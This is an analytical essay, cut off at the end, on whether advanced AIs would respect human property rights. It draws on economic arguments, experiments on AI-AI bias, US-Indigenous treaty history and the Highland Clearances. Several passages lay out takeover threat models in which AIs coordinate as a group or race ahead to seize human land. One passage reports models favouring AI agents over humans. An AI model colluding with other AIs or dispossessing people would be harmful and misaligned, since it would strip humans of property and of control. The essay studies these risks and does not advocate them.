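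Unlike hens, humans hold title to property, and they would appear in the same land registers and shareholder lists as AIs, which favours Assadi's argument. If an AI bought a field from a person, its title would depend on that person having owned it. Assadi thinks this shared origin matters more than differences in ability. A man selling ice cream on a beach could never understand Amazon's contracts and software, yet Amazon does not rob him. The example gives this view less support than it seems to, though, because the police would stop Amazon even if it had no fear of setting a precedent.

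On the comparison with animals, Assadi borrows a point from the researcher Katja Grace, who argued that the main reason people do not trade with ants is that they cannot talk to them. If ants could understand an offer, people could hire them to clean the inside of pipes. AIs can talk to people, so this obstacle would not arise. But being able to hire ants would not necessarily give people a reason to leave them land that people wanted.

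A more conditional view lies between Hanson's and that of Yudkowsky and Soares. Law can work as a promise by a large majority to side with whoever is attacked. A group that wants to rob a minority must then win over most of that majority, and anyone it approaches has good reason to report it. This can protect the powerless without relying on human sympathy, as long as there are many powerful agents and no small group of them can act alone. A clear line between AIs and humans would weaken the protection in two ways. Each AI could expect the others to side with their own kind, which would make a plot against humans easier to organise. AIs could also treat robbing humans as a special case that did not threaten their own property, since no equally obvious line would divide the remaining AIs. On this view, a wide variety of AIs and human-machine combinations would make humans safer, while separate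 laws for AIs would put humans in more danger. The United States kept its citizens' property secure while dispossessing Indigenous nations, so owners can evidently trust such a line to hold for a long time.

In *What Is Law?* (2012), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast model a seller who can cheat either of two buyers. As at Bruges, a boycott by the victim alone is too weak, so each buyer must also join in when the other is cheated. Boycotts are costly, and a buyer will join only if the shared rule protects that buyer too. The law must therefore protect everyone whose help is needed to punish violations. If AIs could punish one another without human help, their law could work just as well without protecting humans. This is Hart's worry about people whose support a legal system can do without. To be sure of protection, humans would have to be among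 the punishers, or so entangled with them that no workable rule could protect the punishers without protecting humans too.

Assadi answers that the world could divide in many ways other than AIs against humans, and that mixed coalitions are at least as likely. He thinks denying AIs rights would make the division between AIs and humans more obvious, because it would then also separate slaves from masters. Slave revolts have sometimes led to indiscriminate killing, as in 1804, when Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the deaths of the French who remained there.

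### Do AI models side with other AIs?

Several experiments have tested whether language models already treat AIs and humans differently. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models wrote their own versions, then chose between a human version and a model's version of each item, seeing every pair in both orders. For comparison, 13 research assistants made some of the same choices without knowing who had written what.

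| | People chose GPT-4's version | Models chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

The gap was generally smaller for text by the older GPT-3.5, and it disappeared for films. The human sample was also small, with six people for each kind of text.

If each model preferred only its own writing, AIs would have no shared preference that could set them against humans. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the choices and found that models picked their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. That difference could easily be chance, and an effect much above 4 points is unlikely given the data. So the models share a preference for AI writing over human writing, which is less reassuring for humans than if each model favoured only itself. But people can gain the same advantage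 by asking a model to write their advertisement, so the preference concerns style rather than who owns the goods.

The results look better for humans when models are told which participants are human. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 splits, in which more for one always meant less for the other. When both groups consisted of AIs, agents favoured their own group. When they were told that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism vanished, though it could return if they doubted that the others were human. This supports Assadi's suggestion that AIs may divide among themselves rather than unite against people. But Wang and colleagues attribute the fairness towards humans to a norm the models have learned, so it comes from the models'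 values rather than from fear of losing their own points.

Other tests give mixed results. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) asked eight models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms, and the models rated the humans higher. But when the models saw how each had performed and had to bet on one, they disproportionately chose the algorithm, even when it had clearly done worse. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used models' choices between outcomes to estimate how much of one good they would exchange for another. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans.

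These experiments bear on whether AIs would treat humans as a separate group, but not on whether fear for their own property would stop them from acting on that distinction, because the models had no property to lose. Whether the models make the distinction seems to depend heavily on how the task is worded. A developer could probably train them to give either result, so the outcome depends more on training than on law.

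### One AI, or many that act as one

Assadi's argument depends on there being many AIs that arrive gradually and coordinate imperfectly, even if there is no obvious line at which the taking of property would stop. He grants that a single AI able to supply all its own needs would have no reason to respect anyone's property, because other owners' fear of losing theirs could not hurt it.

Whether one AI could pull so far ahead depends partly on how fast AI can improve its own software. Assadi uses a measure called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Improvements come faster and faster if r is above 1 and peter out if it is below 1. He thinks there is about an even chance that r has exceeded 1 in recent years. But he puts the chance of a sudden explosion in software progress at 5% to 10%, because AI would have to rely on the chips it already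 had and produce its own data. He wrote this before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That estimate is evidence that his odds are too low, though a doubling is far from an explosion and Anthropic was still adding computing power.

Assadi expects that if AI arrives gradually, there will be a long period when AIs are better than people at some things and worse at others. They would work alongside people, save money and come to rely on the existing property system. He contrasts this with the British colonisation of Tasmania, which he considers the most plausible case in which taking everything was in the stronger side's interest. In Tasmania, the technological gap was enormous from the start, and the two sides had never shared a legal system.

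Many AIs could still behave like one. Assadi argues that even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreements when they hide what they know or cannot bind themselves to keep their word, so he doubts that AIs will ever coordinate perfectly. But coordination depends on the number of separate sets of goals, which may be much smaller than the number of AIs because copies of one model can act as one. If a handful of companies supplied nearly all the models, there could be equally few owners who might fear one another, and they could make a private deal much more easily than 49 states can.

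Having many independent AIs creates a different danger. On AXRP, Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property even though doing so was not really in its interest. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would do it is 63%. After the first theft, property would be less secure anyway, so the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this worrying, but thought that AIs might punish the first thief to protect the property system. To do that, the AIs would have to agree that robbing a human counts as theft, which Yudkowsky and Soares dispute.

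Assadi puts the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10% if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He attributes most of this risk to the possibility that a single AI or a tightly coordinated group races ahead. The figures do not measure the risk of falling below the pre-AI baseline. Assadi expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property, and says only that this would be very different from everyone losing everything.

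### Landowners who kept their titles

Humans could also keep everything they own and still lose control of the economy. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that this happened to landed aristocracies. Before the Industrial Revolution, they owned most of the capital and ran most governments, so they seemed well placed to own the factories too. Within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

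Millidge explains this partly by the arrival of a new kind of capital. Factories earned far more than farmland, and most of the growth went to new firms in which outsiders could not easily buy a share. Landlords also couldn't charge industrialists as much rent as the industrialists would have paid. Landlords knew how much wheat a field yielded and could take nearly all of a tenant's surplus, but they didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn. The industrialists reinvested the difference, and their wealth compounded. Finally, a company's managers usually know much more about it than its shareholders do and have more say in what it does. AI managers would have an even greater advantage over human shareholders.

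Even small losses can add up to shrink existing owners' share. If it falls by 1% in each round of investment, they have 37% of their original share left after a hundred rounds. Millidge suspects that existing owners capture less than half of the new value. If their share halved each round, they would have about 3% of the original left after five rounds.

But humans could own a shrinking share of the economy without becoming poorer. If the economy grew by 30% a year while the human share fell by 10% a year, humans would have about an eighth of their original share after twenty years, but their property would be worth 23 times as much. Millidge expects most people to live much better than today during such a period. AIs would also be less tempted to steal a small share. However, AIs whose wealth had grown much more could outbid people for farmland or electricity, and Millidge lists being priced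 out of energy among the long-term threats to human survival.

Owners who have lost control can also lose property lawfully. Hanson noted that natives of a democracy might worry that immigrants would vote to overturn the law under which the natives had prospered. AIs with the vote could support a tax on land that its owner doesn't work. Retired AIs would pay the tax too, so it would not look like an attack on humans or frighten owners the way a seizure would. AIs close to retirement might oppose it, but those with decades of work ahead would gain from it long before they had to pay.

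## Treaties between the United States and Indigenous nations

The United States acquired its land largely by contract. It ratified about 368 treaties with Indigenous nations between 1778 and 1868, according to *1871*, American Indian's history of how treaty-making ended. Kades's *The Dark Side of Efficiency* cites the legal scholar Felix Cohen, who held that the country had paid for nearly all of its land. Yet the nations that sold the land ended up with little land or money.

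Indigenous nations lost their leverage gradually, while treaties, payments and court cases continued, so scholars can compare the terms the nations got at each stage. The United States also wanted their land much more than their labour. Similarly, AI that had no use for human work might still have a use for people's land.

### When buying was cheaper than fighting

In the 1790s the United States had little money and only a small army, and it feared an invasion from British Canada. Indigenous nations could fight beside it or join a European power against it. They also held land that the government hoped to buy and resell to pay its debts. The government therefore treated them as sovereign. Under a 1790 law, the only way to get valid title to Indigenous land was through a public treaty made under federal authority.

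War with Indigenous nations was dangerous for the United States. Windisch (2018) describes an alliance of nations in the Ohio Country that frustrated the government for a decade. In November 1791 its warriors killed more than 600 of General Arthur St. Clair's soldiers in one morning. The next year Secretary of State Thomas Jefferson wrote to a frontier judge that the United States considered "an Indian war too serious a thing to risk" for a few intruders, whose settlements would cost other citizens a thousand times their value in taxes. Jefferson thought it "more just and less expensive" to send soldiers against the intruders.

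The intruders had different incentives, because they would get the land while taxpayers elsewhere would pay for much of a war. In the 1780s Kentucky militiamen murdered a Shawnee chief who was carrying an American flag and a copy of the treaty that guaranteed his people's rights.

The alliance's victory also gave the United States a reason to rearm. Many Americans had seen a standing army as a threat to liberty, but Windisch argues that the defeat persuaded them that an army might be the only way to protect it. A new army beat the alliance in 1794, and a year later the defeated nations ceded most of what is now Ohio. Fear of the alliance had restrained the government, but it had also led the government to work to remove the threat.

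### Raid or trade

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994) explains the shift from purchase to war with a simple model. Each side compares what it can expect from fighting and from negotiating. Fighting destroys lives and money, so both sides can usually gain by agreeing on a price, provided negotiating is easy enough.

As an invented example, suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers who have a 90% chance of winning it by force. If fighting would cost them 20, they can expect to gain 70 from a war. They do better to buy the land for 10, even if the negotiations cost another 10, because that leaves them with 80. But if somebody else pays for the fighting, a war is worth 90 to the settlers, so they prefer it to the purchase. Even if the nation gave its land away, the negotiations would still cost the settlers 10, so they would do no better than by fighting.

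A standing army is the "somebody else" in this example. Settlers who relied on a militia had to fight or pay for the fighting themselves, whereas an army spread the cost over all taxpayers. It also created full-time officers and military bureaucrats whose careers and budgets grew when there were wars to fight, according to Anderson's later book, which Birzer (2017) quotes in *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*.

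The counts of treaties and battles fit this account. Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles increased sharply while treaty-making ended.

The model also explains why a nation might sell land cheaply without a battle. A side that expects to lose a war will accept very little to avoid fighting, as in Salib and Goldstein's example of a war that the AI would almost certainly win. A peaceful sale can therefore reflect the seller's weakness as easily as good terms.

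Kades objects that raiding and trading were never separate choices, because the United States mixed force, threats and purchase to get land at the lowest total cost. Kades thinks it would have been more brutal, or more humane, if that had been cheaper. The Supreme Court helped to keep prices down in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) by confirming that only the government could buy Indigenous land, which stopped settlers from bidding against one another. The German merchants at Bruges had won better terms by acting together, but in North America the buyers acted together, so each Indigenous nation had only one customer.

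Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, build coercion into the model. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, the Indigenous people choose how hard to resist, and then the settlers make an offer for the land. Violence here includes threats, and settlement that drives away game and spreads disease. In this model, settlers use violence even when they go on to buy the land, because it lowers the price. They use more violence when resistance is harder for the Indigenous people to sustain, and less when violence is harder for the settlers to sustain. When a people depends heavily on settler goods, payment is worth more to them, so war is less likely but the settlers can also offer less.

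Actual prices were low. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) tested a similar theory on the treaties and concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less. In 1851 the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota for $1,410,000, according to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*. That is about 6 cents an acre, while settlers had to pay the government at least $1.25 an acre. The government then failed to pay what it had promised. After a crop failure in 1862, the Santee were desperate for food and tried to take the land back by force. They lost within about a month, and the government hanged 38 of them.

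### How much the army explains

The army's role is the most disputed part of the raid-or-trade account, and the account's advocates disagree about when the army became important. Reason magazine dates the change to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* puts it after the Civil War.

StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Samuel Watson's history of the officer corps reports that from the early 1820s to the start of the Mexican War in 1846, the army spent more time protecting Indigenous people from settlers than protecting settlers from them. Militias could be extremely violent. In 1864, Colorado volunteers who had enlisted for 100 days massacred peaceful Cheyenne at Sand Creek. History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* notes that an army court of inquiry condemned the massacre, and that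 someone shot dead a captain who had refused to take part and had testified.

Counts of battles also miss a lot of killing. The army had fought more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes with Indigenous people by 1900, but Wooster notes in *Military-Indian Conflict* that uncounted clashes with civilian volunteers and state units caused thousands more casualties. The early decades were probably less peaceful than the ratio of treaties to battles suggests.

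Another possible explanation for the later wars is that the land was harder to buy. According to The American Conservative, eastern farming nations had clear rights that their neighbours respected, but the Plains nations followed the bison and found it harder to enforce a claim, so a buyer could be less sure of getting good title. Historians of Indigenous property reply that the Plains nations did have rights, but of a different kind. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo suggest that a stronger attachment to the land could also have made peaceful sales less likely.

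The basic comparison between the cost of fighting and the cost of buying still holds, but a stronger army was only one of several things that changed how the two compared.

### Harsher terms, two decades before the wars

The wording of the treaties is better evidence of bargaining power than the number of battles. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* describes how the political scientist Spirling collected about 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911 and used software to arrange them on a scale by the similarity of their text. Using well-known examples, Spirling worked out that the scale ran from mild terms to harsh ones that required nations to give up a lot of land and resources.

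Spirling's *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012) examines whether the terms of agreements with Indigenous nations depended on who negotiated them. In 1871 Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with these nations, which gave the House of Representatives much more influence, but the terms hardly changed. The main change came in the 1820s, when the terms became harsher as the United States grew stronger and the nations weaker. The article attributes the worsening terms over the century to the United States' relative economic and military power.

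Treaty terms were getting worse for Indigenous nations about twenty years before battles began to outnumber treaties. In the 1820s, anyone judging the relationship by the absence of war would have thought it was going well.

Spirling concludes that when one side is overwhelmingly powerful, specific institutional arrangements make little difference to the weaker side. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the reform of 1871 replaced one group of American negotiators with another, and neither answered to Indigenous voters. It can't show what would have happened if the nations had held seats in Congress or had access to a court with its own means of enforcement.

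Records of land transfers also show the pressure that settlers created. Between 1790 and 1871, a nation was more likely to cede land in a county in a given decade if a neighbouring county was already settled, even sparsely, after allowing for the number of settlers in the county itself. The non-Indigenous population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, which greatly increased demand for land. Rising demand normally brings an owner with secure rights a higher price. Indigenous nations instead got worse terms, as people who wanted their land could increasingly get it without paying a fair price.

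### Signed agreements that did not last

Even when a nation accepted bad terms, it could not rely on the government to keep them. The government returned to many areas for a second agreement, and in some places it made five separate land transfers by treaty, law or presidential order, often after breaking the earlier terms. For example, it reduced the Great Sioux reservation when prospectors found minerals in the Dakotas.

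The Senate could also change an agreement after the other side had signed it. It amended the Fort Laramie treaty of 1851, and not all the tribes had agreed to the changes, according to an official note reproduced by the University of Nebraska–Lincoln.

In California, also in 1851, federal negotiators made 18 treaties with more than 100 nations. The nations agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres in return for keeping 8.5 million, along with other rights and resources. California held the balance of power in the Senate, which rejected all 18 treaties and kept them secret. The nations lost all the land, including the 8.5 million acres they had meant to keep, and received no compensation.

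Senator John Weller of California said that some of the reservations contained gold. He predicted that white miners would come as soon as it became profitable to dig there, and that "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the ...". Sixty years earlier Jefferson had thought it cheaper to use soldiers against intruders than to fight a war on their behalf, but by 1851 no California nation could threaten a war serious enough to make that true.

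### A court victory for the Cherokee

The Cherokee used American law more than almost any other Indigenous nation. They had a written constitution, productive farms and treaties with the federal government. Georgia wanted their land, especially after prospectors found gold on it, and tried to extend its laws over them. In 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear their case against the state, ruling that the Cherokee were a "domestic dependent nation" and could not sue as a foreign one.

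A second case avoided that obstacle. Georgia had sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary, to four years of hard labour for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Court ruled that the state's laws had no force in Cherokee territory.

Georgia kept Worcester in prison until the following year. President Andrew Jackson, who supported removing the Cherokee, wrote that the decision "has fell still born" because the Court could not make Georgia obey. In 1835 federal negotiators signed a removal treaty with a small group of Cherokee who had no authority to speak for the nation. The nation protested, but the Senate ratified the treaty. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 people to leave for what is now Oklahoma, and perhaps 4,000 died.

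The Supreme Court upheld the Cherokee's rights, but the people who controlled the soldiers wanted the Cherokee to leave. To enforce the ruling, officials would have had to act against Georgia's voters and the president's policy, which they don't have to do when a tenant wins a case against a bank.

Nations that had won no such victory sometimes kept more of their land. The government also urged Indigenous communities in Michigan to move west. Most refused, and only 651 of roughly 8,000 people left. The refusal probably succeeded mainly because settlers wanted Michigan's land less than Georgia's. Some communities had also saved the payments from earlier land sales and used them to buy land at ordinary public auctions. By 1850 about 6,000 Indigenous people were still living in Michigan, on reservations or on land they had bought.

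### Whether removal paid

Assadi, who argues that AIs would respect human property to protect their own, doubts that Indian removal served the United States' interests, though it looks like a clear case of a stronger party taking what it wanted because it could. Jefferson had wanted Indigenous nations to take up intensive farming so that they would need less land and could sell the rest without suffering. Assadi thinks this policy was working well for the Cherokee and others until Jackson abandoned it, out of racist ideology and because the government lacked the police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. Other nations then had less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars worse.

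Assadi may well be right that the United States as a whole would have done better to keep its promises. When the Seminole in Florida resisted removal, the resulting war lasted from 1835 to 1842. About 5,000 regular soldiers and nearly 20,000 volunteers fought in it, and almost 1,500 of the regulars died.

But the United States as a whole did not make the decision. Georgians got farms and gold, while the burden fell on taxpayers and soldiers from every state. The raid-or-trade model predicts such bad bargains when those who gain from a seizure can shift the burden to others. AIs could do the same if a few of them took human land and all of them suffered the disruption. Humans would still lose the land, even if the seizure left AIs as a whole worse off.

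The claim that the government lacked police is partly true. An 1807 law allowed the government to use soldiers against squatters, though it rarely did. Murtazashvili's *Property rights, selective enforcement, and the destruction of wealth on Indian lands* describes nearly eight decades of failed attempts to keep squatters off federal land. Squatters formed clubs to defend one another's claims, and there were too many of them to remove.

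Settlers also had votes. From 1830 Congress passed a series of laws that let squatters buy the land they had occupied, and in 1841 it made the arrangement permanent. In 1862 it began giving land away. Settlers also served the government as a cheap militia along the border, and Kades adds that they weakened Indigenous resistance by spreading disease and thinning out game. The government had some capacity to remove people, since it marched 16,000 Cherokee out of their homes, but it used that capacity against the group whose support it didn't need.

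The settlers' titles remained secure throughout. Murtazashvili notes that by the end of the century, millions of people owned land outright and had little reason to fear that the government would take it. The seizures had not frightened them as Assadi's argument would suggest, because they could see that only some groups were losing land. Murtazashvili uses the term selective enforcement for a system in which the state protects the property of some groups but not others.

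### The end of treaty-making

By the 1860s many officials thought treaties with Indigenous nations no longer made sense, though the Senate still ratified 59 of them in that decade. Congress had already approved a railway to the Pacific across land it didn't own, and promised to end Indigenous title along the route "as rapidly as may be". Members of the House also resented having to fund agreements that only the Senate could vote on.

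Ely Parker, a Seneca who had been Ulysses Grant's military secretary and was now commissioner of Indian affairs, wrote that a treaty requires two powers, "each possessing sufficient authority and force to compel a compliance". Indigenous nations no longer had that force, so Parker wanted the government to stop pretending they did. It is unclear, according to *American Indian*, whether Parker believed this or was following the official line. Representative Aaron Sargent of California similarly argued that treaties had been reasonable when there were great confederated nations on the border, but that "the whole thing is changed".

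In 1871 Congress ended treaty-making through one sentence in a spending bill, and no Indigenous leader had a say in the decision. Senator Eugene Casserly of California warned that it was the first step in "a great scheme of spoliation".

The change was smaller in practice than it sounds. Congress kept the existing treaties in force, and negotiators kept making agreements, which both houses now had to approve. This helps explain why Spirling found no sudden worsening of terms after 1871. The old treaties were also less secure than they appeared, since the Supreme Court held in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) that Congress could break them whenever it chose.

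### Old treaties in modern courts

United States courts began to enforce these treaties in the late 20th century, when the country was far stronger than it had been in 1871. This is hard to explain if law binds only those who need or fear the other side.

The first major case concerned salmon. In the mid-1850s, the governor of Washington Territory negotiated land cessions with nations that still outnumbered settlers and trappers by more than four to one, according to FlashPoint's *Indian Affairs*. The nations kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" the settlers. In 1974, federal judge George Boldt ruled that this right entitled them to up to half of the catch, although they had been getting only a small fraction of it. State officials and fishermen resisted fiercely, but federal courts took over much of the fishery's management, and the Supreme Court largely upheld the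 ruling in 1979.

An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Congress took the land in 1877, after the discovery of gold, without the consent the treaty required. In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus a century of interest, more than $100 million in total, but did not return the land. The Sioux have refused the money, which has since grown to well over $1 billion, because accepting it could mean giving up their claim.

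*McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) concerned the Creek, whom the government had also removed from the Southeast. The Court ruled five to four that Congress had never abolished their reservation, which covers about 3 million acres and most of the city of Tulsa. Oklahoma therefore had no power to prosecute tribal members for serious crimes there. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Court would "hold the government to its word". In 2022 the Court narrowed the ruling's effect by letting states prosecute non-Indigenous people who commit crimes against Indigenous people on reservations.

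These cases are evidence against the claim that a strong party keeps its word only out of need or fear. Judges also relied on a principle dating from *Worcester*, that courts read unclear treaty terms as the Indigenous signatories would have understood them. Although the 1832 ruling failed to protect the Cherokee, it helped other nations more than a century later.

Much else had changed by then. Indigenous Americans had been citizens since 1924. They had votes, lawyers and access to the same courts as everyone else. The federal government brought the salmon case on the nations' behalf and could overcome a state's resistance. Many other Americans had come to see the old seizures as wrong. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo find that such outside support reduces violence and raises compensation even if the imbalance of power remains. For humans facing much stronger AI, similar support would have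 to come from some of the AIs.

Compliance also required the United States to give up less than it once had. The country already held the continent, and the courts were asking for a share of the salmon, a sum of money and a change in who prosecutes crimes. *McGirt* did not change private land titles in Tulsa, and Congress could still abolish the reservation with a clear enough law. Keeping the treaties of the 1820s and 1830s would have meant giving up land the country badly wanted, and it broke the promises in them within years.

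Enforcement came too late to restore what the nations had before. In the 19th century the peoples of the Plains were among the tallest in the world, a sign that they ate well. Murtazashvili cites a 2008 figure that put Native American income per person at about a third of the US average.

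## Scottish tenants, Athenian allies and the rulers of Bengal

The United States had little use for the labour of Indigenous nations. By contrast, Highland landlords at first needed soldiers from their tenants, Athens needed warships from its allies, and the East India Company needed permission to trade from the rulers of Bengal. In each case the weaker party could refuse. Historians know roughly when each need ended, so they can examine what happened to the weaker party afterwards and how long the change took.

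### When Highland chiefs needed soldiers

Until 1746 the British state could not enforce its laws in much of the Highlands. A chief's status, and even his life, depended on how many armed men he could call on (Hunter, *The making of the crofting community, 1746-1930*, 1974). One chief said his rent-roll consisted of five hundred fighting men. Chiefs let most of their land cheaply to kinsmen known as tacksmen, who supplied soldiers in war and sublet the land to the families who farmed it. The Earl of Selkirk wrote in *On Emigration and the State of the Highlands* (1805) that these families handed their farms down from father to son. They believed they had a legal right to the land as long as they paid the old rent and performed the usual services. The belief had no basis in law, but chiefs generally respected it.

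A chief could have earned more by renting his land to the highest bidder, but he would have offended the tacksmen who kept him safe. The dukes of Argyll were among the first to break with custom and invite bids, decades before 1746. Hunter points out that they had a power base outside the Highlands, and that chiefs without one could change very little.

In 1745 a Highland army fighting for the exiled Stuart kings came within 127 miles of London. The government defeated it at Culloden the following April, then disarmed all the clans, including those that had not rebelled, and abolished the chiefs' powers as judges. Chiefs no longer needed private armies and could no longer keep them. In 1774 one Highlander wrote that only their wealth counted: "the number and weight of their Guineas only are put in the scale".

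Some landlords had raised their rents steeply by 1750, but most took longer. Selkirk thought that chiefs who had grown up under the old system often valued their people's attachment more than money, and that little changed until that generation had died. Habit and affection therefore protected many tenants for some decades after the chiefs stopped needing them, but the chiefs' heirs had grown up in different circumstances and felt less bound to the tenants.

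The Highland Clearances were the evictions that emptied whole districts between about 1760 and 1860. Devine (1987) warns that they did not follow automatically from the events of 1746. The state had been extending its power in the Highlands since the early 1600s, and major changes in landholding began two decades or more after Culloden. Devine thinks the huge growth in demand for Highland goods in the late 18th century did much more to start them. The two explanations are compatible, since disarmament removed a chief's reason for keeping tenants on the old terms and the market for wool then gave him a reason to evict them.

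Landlords still had some use for soldiers, because they could gain money and favour by raising regiments for the British army. *The Rehabilitation of the Highlander, 1745-1830* (Clyde 1990) describes how they drew on clan loyalty to recruit for the Seven Years' War and the American War of Independence. By the 1790s they were threatening families with eviction to fill their quotas. A landlord who alienated his tenants risked only a smaller regiment, whereas a chief who alienated his men before 1746 might have had nobody to defend him.

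### Sheep in the glens and people on the shore

James Loch, who managed the Sutherland estate, wrote that the demand for wool let Highland owners charge four times as much for their land as before. Sheep farming also needed very few people. According to Devine, the usual ratio was one shepherd to 600 sheep. Sutherland had about 15,000 sheep in 1811 and 130,000 in 1820, when that ratio would have required about 220 shepherds. Between about 1810 and 1825, the estate moved an estimated 8,000 to 9,000 people from the interior to the coast. In Inverness-shire, the number of sheep rose from 50,000 in 1800 to 700,000 in 1880.

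Selkirk argued that the old Highlands had held almost as many families as the land could feed, but that wherever owners followed their private interest, they kept only the people they needed to work the farms.

At this stage most landlords moved people to the coast instead of expelling them, because they wanted their labour there. Landlords in Sutherland wanted fishermen, while those in the Hebrides, the islands off the west coast, wanted people to make kelp, an alkali that soap and glass manufacturers bought. Workers cut seaweed, often standing in the sea for hours, then dried it and burned it in stone kilns. The price of kelp rose from about £2 a ton in the 1760s to about £10 in the 1790s, when war cut off Spanish supplies, and for a time it reached £20. By 1815 kelp employed 25,000 to 30,000 people in the western Highlands and islands, according to Devine. Historic Environment Scotland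 puts the figure for all of Scotland at 60,000 in the early 19th century.

These workers got poor terms even though the landlords needed them. The landlords established legal rights to the seaweed, which made them the only buyers of the kelp made on their estates. They divided the land into smallholdings called crofts, which they deliberately made too small to support a family, and set rents that tenants could not pay from farming alone, so that tenants had to make kelp. When a ton of kelp sold for £20, the workers who made it got about £2, and much of that went back to the landlord as rent.

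### The law that kept tenants at home

Emigration to America was the best alternative these tenants had. More than 4,000 people are known to have left the Highlands in 1801 and 1802, and observers expected up to 20,000 more to go in 1803. On Lord MacDonald's estate in Skye, where managers were about to replace the old farms with crofts, about two-thirds of the tenants in two parishes had begun preparing to leave. The threat of losing their labour led MacDonald to postpone the change for a year in April 1803, and most of them decided to stay.

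Two months later Parliament greatly weakened the threat with the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which limited the number of people a ship could carry and set minimum supplies of food, water and medicine. The Highland Society of Edinburgh, dominated by landowners, had been campaigning for a law against emigration. The Act's supporters presented it as humane, but the standards were oddly generous. Selkirk noted that the Society had recommended seven pounds of meat a week for every passenger, including babies, although one survey had found Highland farming families who ate less than five pounds in a year. The fare to Nova Scotia rose from about £4 to £10 or more.

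Selkirk had his own interest in opposing the bill, since he wanted settlers for Canada. But Charles Hope, the government's chief law officer in Scotland, who had drawn up the bill, confirmed the suspicion in an 1804 letter, writing that he had intended it "indirectly to prevent the effects of that pernicious Spirit of discontent". About a hundred families from one Skye parish sold their animals and left anyway, but most tenants could not afford to. MacDonald went ahead with the crofts, and his rents from Skye rose from £5,550 in 1799 to about £14,000 in 1811.

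The landlords' friends in Parliament had used the law to weaken the tenants' leverage, much as the Russian state did when it tied peasants to the land.

### When the landlords changed their minds

In the early 1820s the government cut import duties on barilla, a foreign alkali that competed with kelp. It also reduced the tax on salt, which chemists had learned to turn into cheap alkali, and abolished that tax in 1825. The average price of kelp at Liverpool fell from nearly £7 a ton in 1826 to £3 13s. in 1828, less than the £3 17s. or so that landlords had spent on making and shipping each ton during the boom.

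In 1819 Stewart Mackenzie of Seaforth, who owned the island of Lewis, asked whether the government would help him ship out 5,000 people and replace them with sheep, or "mutton in lieu of man". In 1823 he complained that other landlords would not let their tenants emigrate while their kelp was worth anything, and he predicted that they would change their minds within five years. They did, and the landowners who had campaigned for the restrictions of 1803 were delighted when Parliament removed them in 1827.

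In 1816 Duncan Shaw, who managed the Clanranald estate on South Uist and Benbecula, took great care not to provoke emigration, because the estate needed kelp workers. In 1827 he proposed shipping at least 3,000 people to America, almost half the population of the two islands. When the government refused to help with the cost, Shaw drew up a smaller plan. He would leave the people of Benbecula, who made the best kelp, where they were "while the kelp is at all worth manufacturing". In the middle of South Uist, where the trade no longer paid, he would evict more than 900 people and let the land to sheep farmers. The estate used the plan as a guide, though it did not follow it exactly, and cleared several townships.

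This is stronger evidence than the change after 1746. Within eleven years, the same manager went from trying to keep people to trying to remove them, although their legal position had not weakened and they had not changed their behaviour. He also treated people on the same estate differently according to whether their work still made money.

There were other causes too. Devine stresses that the Highlands had been very poor long before the clearances. By the 1820s cattle prices had fallen, the population was still growing, and landlords feared having to feed their tenants in bad years. Many landlords were also deep in debt, and Clanranald and several others eventually had to sell their land. But the landlords had caused some of the overcrowding themselves by dividing the land into crofts and discouraging people from leaving. The population of South Uist more than tripled between 1755 and 1831.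 Landlords began to call these people "redundant" when kelp was no longer profitable.

Few landlords could afford to pay for emigration in the 1820s, but landlords later did so on a large scale, especially during the potato famine that began in 1846. Many tenants then faced eviction whether or not they accepted a paid passage to North America or Australia. Over the next ten years, according to Devine, about 16,000 people accepted help from landlords or charities to emigrate. Estimates of how many people the clearances displaced altogether range from 70,000 to more than 150,000.

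### Resistance and the Crofters' Act

Highland tenants could still make eviction unpleasant for their landlords. The historian Eric Richards counted at least forty clashes between 1800 and 1855. Villagers, usually with women at the front, seized and burned eviction papers and drove off constables with stones. The authorities sent in troops ten times, but news that soldiers were coming was usually enough to end the resistance. Tenants typically delayed their eviction but did not prevent it.

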